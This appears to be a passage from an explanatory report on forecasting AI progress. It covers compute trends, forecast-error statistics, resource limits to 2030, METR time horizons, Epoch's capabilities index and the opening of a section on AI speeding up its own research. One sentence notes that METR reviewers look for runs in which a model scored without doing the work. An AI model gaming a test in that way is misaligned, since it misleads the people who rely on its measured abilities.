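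Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so matching Deep Blue would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and by 2006 a program on a personal computer played about as well as Deep Blue with far less computing. The comparison therefore depends as much on the quality of the chess program as on the player's brain.

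None of this changes the date by more than a decade or two, since computing power grows a hundredfold in ten years. A more important limitation is that the calculation covers only the computing needed to run a brain, and a person also spends decades learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Moravec's rate a lifetime of learning takes about 10^23 operations. A $1,000 machine that matches a brain would need thirty years to perform them.

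### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth processes follow S-curves, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for unlimited exponential growth.

Exponential growth and an S-curve are hard to distinguish from early data. On the standard S-curve, a quantity at 10% of its ceiling still has 90% of its original percentage growth rate. Yet even if it kept growing at the original rate, it would reach the ceiling after only 3.3 more doublings.

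Kurzweil replies that each technology has its own S-curve, and a new technology takes over as the old one's curve flattens. Computing moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Moravec recounts that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that progress was near its end. They expected trouble from the wavelength of light, heat and radiation. They also worried that each component depended on so few deliberately added impurity atoms that random variation would spoil most components. Chip makers overcame all of these problems, often with solutions that had existed in laboratories for years. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres, Moravec expected the same outcome.

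He was right about the outcome, but he expected switches based on quantum interference to begin to take over, and they did not. The speed of single processors levelled off in the mid-2000s, as Modis might have predicted, and growth continued mainly because manufacturers put more processors on each chip. The whole succession of technologies is probably part of a larger S-curve, as Modis could argue, since atoms have a minimum size. But this doesn't show when growth will level off, and a forecaster who had expected the ceiling in 1976 or 1996 would have missed most of the growth.

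### Starting from resources instead of present abilities

Erdil (2025) defends a version of Moravec's approach in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He was then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. He accepts that extrapolating from past performance works well for tasks that AI can already do passably. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends asking how hard they are and what resources a human brain needs for them.

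His main evidence is the record of people who based their predictions on what AI could do at the time. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would do best where a programmer could specify the procedure, just before learning machines removed that requirement. Economists later described AI as a technology for making predictions cheap, shortly before it began to write essays and software. A 2016 table of AI's capabilities did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

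Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but the 20% leaves out whatever else AI learns to do during those ten years.

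His alternative is a list of resources that should be enough for any mental task a person can do:

- 10^15 operations per second to run the system
- 10^24 operations to train it, about thirty years at that speed
- as much training data as a person receives in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with far less than 10^45 operations of search

Erdil thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks. He doesn't know how much computing it will take to find the algorithm. The field has used somewhere from 10^26 to 10^30 operations so far, and he spreads his probability evenly over every order of magnitude from there to 10^45. He expects total use to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude and give a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this in case the model is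 wrong, which leaves about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He says the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The 10% mostly reflects ignorance, since only a lack of knowledge justifies spreading the probability evenly. Erdil also leaves out some of the method's failures. In 1974, Moravec reasoned from resources and thought human-level AI might be ten years and a few billion dollars away. Still, the method helps correct forecasts that assume AI won't progress beyond its current abilities. It also helps predict which abilities will come first. Erdil expects AI to do well where it has plenty of data and where evolution has given people no special advantage, so scientific reasoning should come before skilled movement. This fits recent experience better than Moravec's landscape did.

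### The change of slope around 2010

Learning takes so much computing that researchers now track training compute, the total computation used to train a system, as well as computing per dollar. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues estimated training compute for more than a hundred notable systems going back to the 1950s. They found that it doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every six months after that.

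The early part of this record doesn't fit Moravec's claim that AI's computing power did not grow for thirty years. Doubling every 20 months from 1960 to 1990 multiplies training compute by about 260,000. Both accounts may be roughly true, because the record has few systems from before 1980 and covers notable projects, whereas Moravec was describing the typical laboratory.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training compute had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. By its estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Individual companies do not always follow the trend. Epoch thought GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted effort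 to later stages of training.

Anyone who extended the earlier trend in 2010 would have expected training compute to grow 64-fold by 2020. At the new rate it grew about a millionfold, which the earlier trend would have taken 33 years to reach. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of 16,000. More data from before 2010 would only have made the forecaster more confident in the old rate.

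Training compute began growing faster because developers started spending much more. Before 2010, it grew about as fast as chips improved. After deep learning proved useful, companies bought many more chips and ran them for longer. A curve of computing per dollar does not predict how much people will spend.

### How wrong a fitted trend usually is

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well extrapolating past trends predicts the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They repeatedly took a past date, fitted the trend to the years before it, and compared the forecast with later costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

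They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose standard deviation is *K*. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year does not lead to a catch-up the next year. Suppose a forecaster looks τ years ahead, using *m* past yearly changes. Two kinds of error build up:

- The τ future shocks add *K*²τ to the variance of the forecast error.
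- The forecaster's estimate of the drift is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The same mistake recurs in each of the τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ².

The total is *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*). The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the total by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), a factor that matters only when there is little data.

For transistors, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year, a price drop of about 39%, and *K* was 0.24. A forecaster with twenty yearly changes who looks ten years ahead expects the logarithm to fall by 5, making transistors 148 times cheaper. The variance is

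0.24² × (10 + 10²/20) × 19/17 = 0.97

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.98, so a typical forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The actual errors had about twice the variance that the simple formula predicts, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula raises the typical factor in this example to 3.7, so transistors would probably become between 40 and 550 times cheaper. At the trend rate, this wide range corresponds to being only 2.6 years early or late.

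Technology trends are fairly dependable, at least for technologies that improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster would not have known at the start which ones to drop. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted.

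Some forecasters predict cost from the total number of units produced instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence to a forecast.

The formula also shows how unusual the change of slope in training compute was. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster-changing technologies had larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.34 for something that changes as fast as training compute did before 2010. With that *K* and twenty years of data, a miss by a factor of 16,000 over ten years is an error of more than five standard deviations, which should almost never happen. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in their series were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts. But they studied costs, and training compute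 can change more abruptly, because a company can decide to spend ten times as much on training next year but can't decide to make transistors ten times cheaper.

### What could slow the growth before 2030

Spending on the largest training runs can't keep growing this fast for long. Cottier and colleagues' *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of these runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $100 million run in 2024 would be followed by one costing $19 billion in 2030 and one costing $1.5 trillion in 2035. A few very large companies could pay $19 billion, but $1.5 trillion would be a noticeable share of the world economy. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimated that continuing the trend to 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, including the cost of building and running the data centres. Whether investors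 will pay depends on how much revenue the systems bring in, so growth in computing power now depends partly on how useful the systems are.

Electric power takes longer to arrange than money. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI estimated that the power used by the largest training runs was more than doubling every year and could reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That would be under 3% of the world's electricity, so getting several gigawatts to one place within a few years is a bigger difficulty than the total supply. Companies can partly avoid this difficulty by building their own gas plants or spreading a training run over several sites.

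Chip supply depends on a few manufacturers, and new factories take years to build. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory those chips need. In late 2025, demand from data centres pushed memory prices up steeply. Such price rises can temporarily reduce computing power per dollar.

Data may limit language models sooner than the other inputs. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and projects that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. If training sets tripled every year after that, they would reach 300 trillion in about two years. Developers can reuse text several times, add images and video, or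 have models practise on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, as they already do in mathematics and programming. These methods help less in fields where answers are hard to check.

In 2024 Epoch AI considered chips, power and data together and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. If training compute grows fourfold each year from the level used for Grok 4, it will reach 2.6 × 10^29 operations at the beginning of 2030. The trend could therefore continue for most of the decade, but it would then be close to Epoch's estimated limit.

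If budgets stopped growing and chips' performance per dollar kept doubling about every two years, training compute would grow less than sixfold in five years, compared with about a thousandfold at the recent rate. Better algorithms, perhaps found with the help of AI, could make up some of the difference. But a forecast of training compute that extended the 2010 to 2025 trend would still be too high, whereas one that extended the trend from before 2010 would have been too low.

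## Tests of recent models and the dispute over the shape of the curve

A forecast of training compute does not predict what the resulting systems will be able to do, and systems now reach near-maximum scores on many benchmarks within months or a few years. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, tries to avoid that limit by expressing a system's ability as a length of human working time. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. Both measures have kept rising, but researchers disagree about which curve they follow and what a given rise means.

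### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions, a place to enter the answer and a program that scores it. Version 1.1 of the test suite has 228 tasks, ranging from simple fact lookups to jobs that take many hours.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people need one hour and four hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of attempts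 at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

The people METR hires are new to the task. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would often be faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

METR then connects an AI model to software tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored without doing the work. The time the model takes doesn't count, though the model is usually several times faster than a person.

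Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A higher α means a higher chance of success at any task length. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds fall by β.

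Suppose that a model has a β of 0.6 and a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes. At 50% the odds are 1, and their logarithm is 0. Since log₂(64) is 6, α must be 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. At 80% the odds are 4, and their logarithm is about 1.39, so

3.6 − 0.6·log₂(*t*) = 1.39

This gives log₂(*t*) = 3.69, so *t* is about 13 minutes. The same model would complete about 35% of tasks that take a person 128 minutes. Its success rate therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 64 minutes.

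A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons on the older version of the suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.4. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who needs dependable results. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

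A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to a working week

The figures below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from version 1.1, released in January 2026 (METR, 2026). Those for later models come from other sources discussed in this section.

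| Released | Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
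| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | On a newer suite |

The doubling time depends on where the line starts:

| Period, in METR's January 2026 data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
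| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shortest doubling time is estimated from fewer than a dozen models, but growth since 2024 has clearly been faster than the older trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff calculates that at the 2019–2025 pace, the best horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. The best horizon had already reached about twice that by September if GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours.

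In April 2026 it was reasonable to doubt whether the most recent acceleration was real. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that a METR researcher had called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concluded that the jump might be a statistical artefact.

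Later results make it less likely that the figure of 12 hours was a lucky overestimate. If it had been, the next models should have seemed no better for a while. Instead, the figure rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, a doubling every four months. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between.

### Running out of difficult tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

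Horizon estimates become unreliable when a model's 50% horizon lies beyond the longest tasks in the test. Suppose that the twenty longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and that a model with a β of 0.6 completes 16 of them, or 80%. The formula then puts its 50% horizon at 79 hours. If the model had completed two fewer tasks, or 70%, the formula would give 43 hours. If β were 0.4 instead, the 80% result would imply a horizon of about 177 hours. No observation in the test can settle which estimate is right, because they all depend on extending the curve past the longest tasks.

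METR can add harder tasks, but doing so also changes its estimates for models it has already tested. In moving from version 1.0 to 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The estimate fell by 35% for the original GPT-4 and by 57% for a later version of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

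In a single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) measured this effect on the seven systems with results from both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope relating new estimates to old ones was 1.206, so a difference of one doubling on the old suite became about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The change of suite alone would therefore shorten an estimated doubling time of six months to five. The confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large as estimated. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would require about 31 systems with results from both versions.

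Smaller decisions also affect the estimates. When METR moved its tests to different software, GPT-4o's measured horizon on identical tasks fell from 9 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to this move. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The random-walk formula for forecast errors doesn't account for these changes, because it is based on a fixed unit of measurement.

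METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and gave results for much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months. That rate is about 110 days per doubling, or tenfold growth a year. The account is second-hand, but it fits the figures above.

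The doubling time of 3.6 months is not evidence of a new acceleration. Faisal compares it with a doubling time of four months on the original chart, but when METR published that chart in March 2025, its figure was about seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is also slower than the 89 days METR found in January for the period since 2024. Because the tasks differ and the starting dates may differ too, one can conclude only that rapid exponential growth had continued into the autumn of 2026.

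### Tasks that need judgement

A program can check the answers to all of METR's original tasks. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Grace's worry about older benchmarks therefore applies to METR's tasks too.

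The November update therefore included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

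The press accounts of the test-design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Perhaps a design could meet METR's minimum standard without being useful to its staff. Either way, the models seem to have improved over the year and were still far less capable at this task than at week-long software tasks.

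Earlier results pointed the same way. METR had found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when someone judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, although the best models had a 50% horizon of about a week on METR's tasks.

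Nobody has shown that ability at work needing judgement doubles as fast as ability at work that can be checked. If it did, models' horizons on uncheckable work would soon reach their current horizons on checkable work. A hundredfold gap would take 6.6 doublings, or two years at 3.6 months each. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work. It has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but only for work that it could score. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in work needing judgement to remain difficult to establish. Two scores a year apart can show improvement, but not whether it is exponential.

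### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks to put models on a single scale. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), was designed to compare models that have no benchmark in common. For example, an old model and a recent one can be connected through the scores of a third model that shares benchmarks with each.

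They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(*s* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

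On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of 10 points. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, they would score 17% and 93%, so the same 1.05 gap in capability would produce a difference of 76 points. The index can keep rising after old benchmarks saturate because new, harder ones are added.

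Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also compared capability with METR's horizons and found a close relationship (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, both near METR's own figures. It also means that a steady rise in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months. (The paper's main text says about five, but four is what its formula gives.)

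Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, where GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gave the model 167, the highest score so far. A data insight from the same month reports a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Judging by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the two scales, 14 points is about 0.6 of the original units, so the pace has hardly changed since Ho and colleagues measured it. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an earlier acceleration, with the best score rising about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, around the time METR's line gets steeper.

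The agreement between the index and METR's horizons is reassuring because the two use mostly different tests. They are not fully independent, since both depend mainly on tasks with answers that can be checked, and the same companies train for those tasks. Among the models METR tested, a five-point rise on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, and people have used that rule to estimate horizons for newer models that METR had not tested. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these estimates are far longer than the tasks on which AI succeeds inside the companies.

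A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because when every model scores near zero, the scores show that a benchmark is hard but give little indication of how hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty.

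### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in absolute terms is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that the slowdown had already begun.

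They also proposed a reason. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem in steps before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

For models without this training, the reasoning term is zero. The base and reasoning parts each follow their own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add, so reasoning could keep the total growing quickly while the base part levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time and still flatten after the last component does. From their fit, they estimate inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.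 After that, continued exponential growth would need another breakthrough.

This resembles Kurzweil's account of computing as a series of S-curves. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but they see no guarantee of another.

To compare the curves, they calculated the mean squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
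|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

The comparison is only weak evidence for the S-curves, although they seem to fit the data much better than the exponential. Ge and colleagues say it isn't rigorous, because their model has more parameters (adjustable numbers). An exponential has two, a single S-curve has three and their two-part model with S-curves has six, and there are only 15 data points. Extra parameters nearly always bring a curve closer to the points it was fitted to, whether or not it predicts new ones any better. Ge and colleagues had no later AI models on which to test their curve's predictions.

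The error measure is a bigger problem. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. On the old suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at twice its true value would add only 29 to the sum of squared errors, while one that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by 10% would add about 300. The table therefore mostly reflects how well each curve matches the last few models. The single S-curve does best partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise this same error.

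The exponential two-part model can reproduce METR's exponential almost exactly when the contribution from reasoning is close to zero, so with the same fitting method it should never do noticeably worse. Yet its error is more than eight times as large, so the difference must come from the fitting method and not from the shape of the curve.

METR also considered S-curves but rejected them. It found no sign of slowing, and without one, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good objection to the February fit, but it also means METR's data can't rule out a ceiling. Ge and colleagues make much the same point and call continued exponential growth plausible.

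Recent models' results count against the single S-curve. A standard S-curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling. In early June 2025 METR's best result on the old suite was o3's 94 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 138 minutes in August. A curve with its inflection point between those values would level off between three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on that suite, near the top of that range. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a working week. The change of test suite can't explain a tenfold miss, since moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by only about half.

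The two-part model has held up better, mostly because it placed the turning point later. If the base part had nearly levelled off by June 2026, the reasoning part could at most about double the horizon from then on. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, and 40 hours is 2.5 times that. But 16 hours was the limit of METR's reliable range, and the true figure may have been 25, which would make the rise 1.6-fold. A further fourfold rise during 2027 would be very hard to reconcile with the model, whereas a slowdown to one more doubling would support it. The ECI, which doesn't use METR's tasks, shows no slowdown so far. It rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than its trend.

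*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also expects the pace to fall, because developers had been increasing the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning, which can't go on indefinitely. Raising the share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning fifty times as much computing without any increase in the total. After that, the share can only double once more, and any further growth has to come from the total. The essay expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027 to something like the earlier exponential rate, not to a plateau. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests that the slowdown hadn't happened yet.

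### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

Even if everyone agreed on the horizons, going from 3 minutes to 30 might not be as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two look the same on METR's chart because each is a tenfold increase. METR's formula also treats them as equal, because it assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

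Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve *f*:

log-odds of success = α − β·*f*(log₂(*t*))

The curve has to rise or stay level as tasks take humans longer, but the data otherwise determine its shape. All the systems share the curve, so it can be read as converting the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, related tasks tend to be hard or easy together, and repeated runs of one system on the same task can have similar results.

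For most lengths the curve is close to a straight line, as METR assumed, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon across most of that range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of human time outside the flat region, but by only 0.2 units inside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30, inside the region, takes 3.3 doublings and therefore about 0.7 units of improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside it, also takes 3.3 doublings but requires 3.3 units. If AI improved by one unit every four months, the first stretch would take under three months and the second over a year. METR's chart would show rapid progress followed by a slowdown, even though AI had improved at a constant rate.

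The best models crossed the flat region during 2024 and early 2025, just when the doubling time seemed to shorten, so the tasks may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but they can't explain all of it. The horizon grew twelvefold in a little over nine months from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly inside the flat region. It grew twelvefold again in a little over eleven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, entirely above that region. If improvement had been steady and the flat region had been as easy to cross as in the invented example, the second gain should have taken several times as long as the first. Either the region is less flat than in the example, or models were improving faster by 2025.

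Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth on the chart. They use release dates only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them, so their model doesn't assume any trend over time. They question what a given distance on the vertical axis means. When they hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, their curves did better than METR's method.

They also confirmed an earlier finding by a METR researcher that predictions improve when every system has the same β. With a common β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. So the unusually wide gap that METR found between the two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 may have been largely noise, as may the impression that this model was strong mainly on long tasks.

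### Too few connected measurements

Costa tried to make a forecast linking training compute to METR's horizons, but found too little public data to do so. He listed 62 systems released up to August 2026, including 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon.

The gaps are systematic. Companies with closed models had mostly stopped releasing the information needed to estimate training compute, so 19 of the 27 had no estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. All the open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a horizon, partly because Costa used only version 1.1 of METR's suite. METR had tested several open-weight models, including some from DeepSeek and Qwen, on the original version, but it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January. Adding the older results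 would bring in more systems but mix two scales that don't match.

A line through seven systems from a few companies can't separate the effect of training compute from the effects of algorithms, data and computing at the time of use, which all improved over the same years. The line also omits the recent closed systems, which matter most for a forecast.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, or 73%, came from METR. This somewhat overstates the concentration, because each of the 26 systems with METR horizons is counted twice, once for its 50% value and once for its 80% value. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa chose the sample himself and warns that it isn't a complete list of systems or of research on testing them.

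A share of 58% is still a lot for one group. All 26 systems took tests from the same collection, with the same human times and scoring programs. If METR's estimates for long tasks are too high, every recent model's horizon will be too high, and adding more models will make the line look better supported without correcting it. A second group could expose such an error by timing its own people on its own long tasks. The ECI can't do this on its own, because Ho and colleagues converted it into hours by fitting it to METR's horizons.

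## Evidence from inside AI companies on whether progress is speeding up

AI companies have records that outside testers lack, such as how their unreleased models score, what their researchers ask AI agents to do, and how often the agents fail. These records matter for extrapolation because people did nearly all the research behind the growth rates measured up to 2025. If AI systems now do a substantial part of that research, and better systems do more of it, a line fitted to the earlier years will underestimate later growth, just as a forecaster in 2010 would have underestimated the growth of training compute.

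### How AI could speed up its own development

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop with three links. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that developers need less training compute to reach a given ability. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models. More capable models then add to the research effort by doing some of the researchers' work. The strengths of the links multiply:

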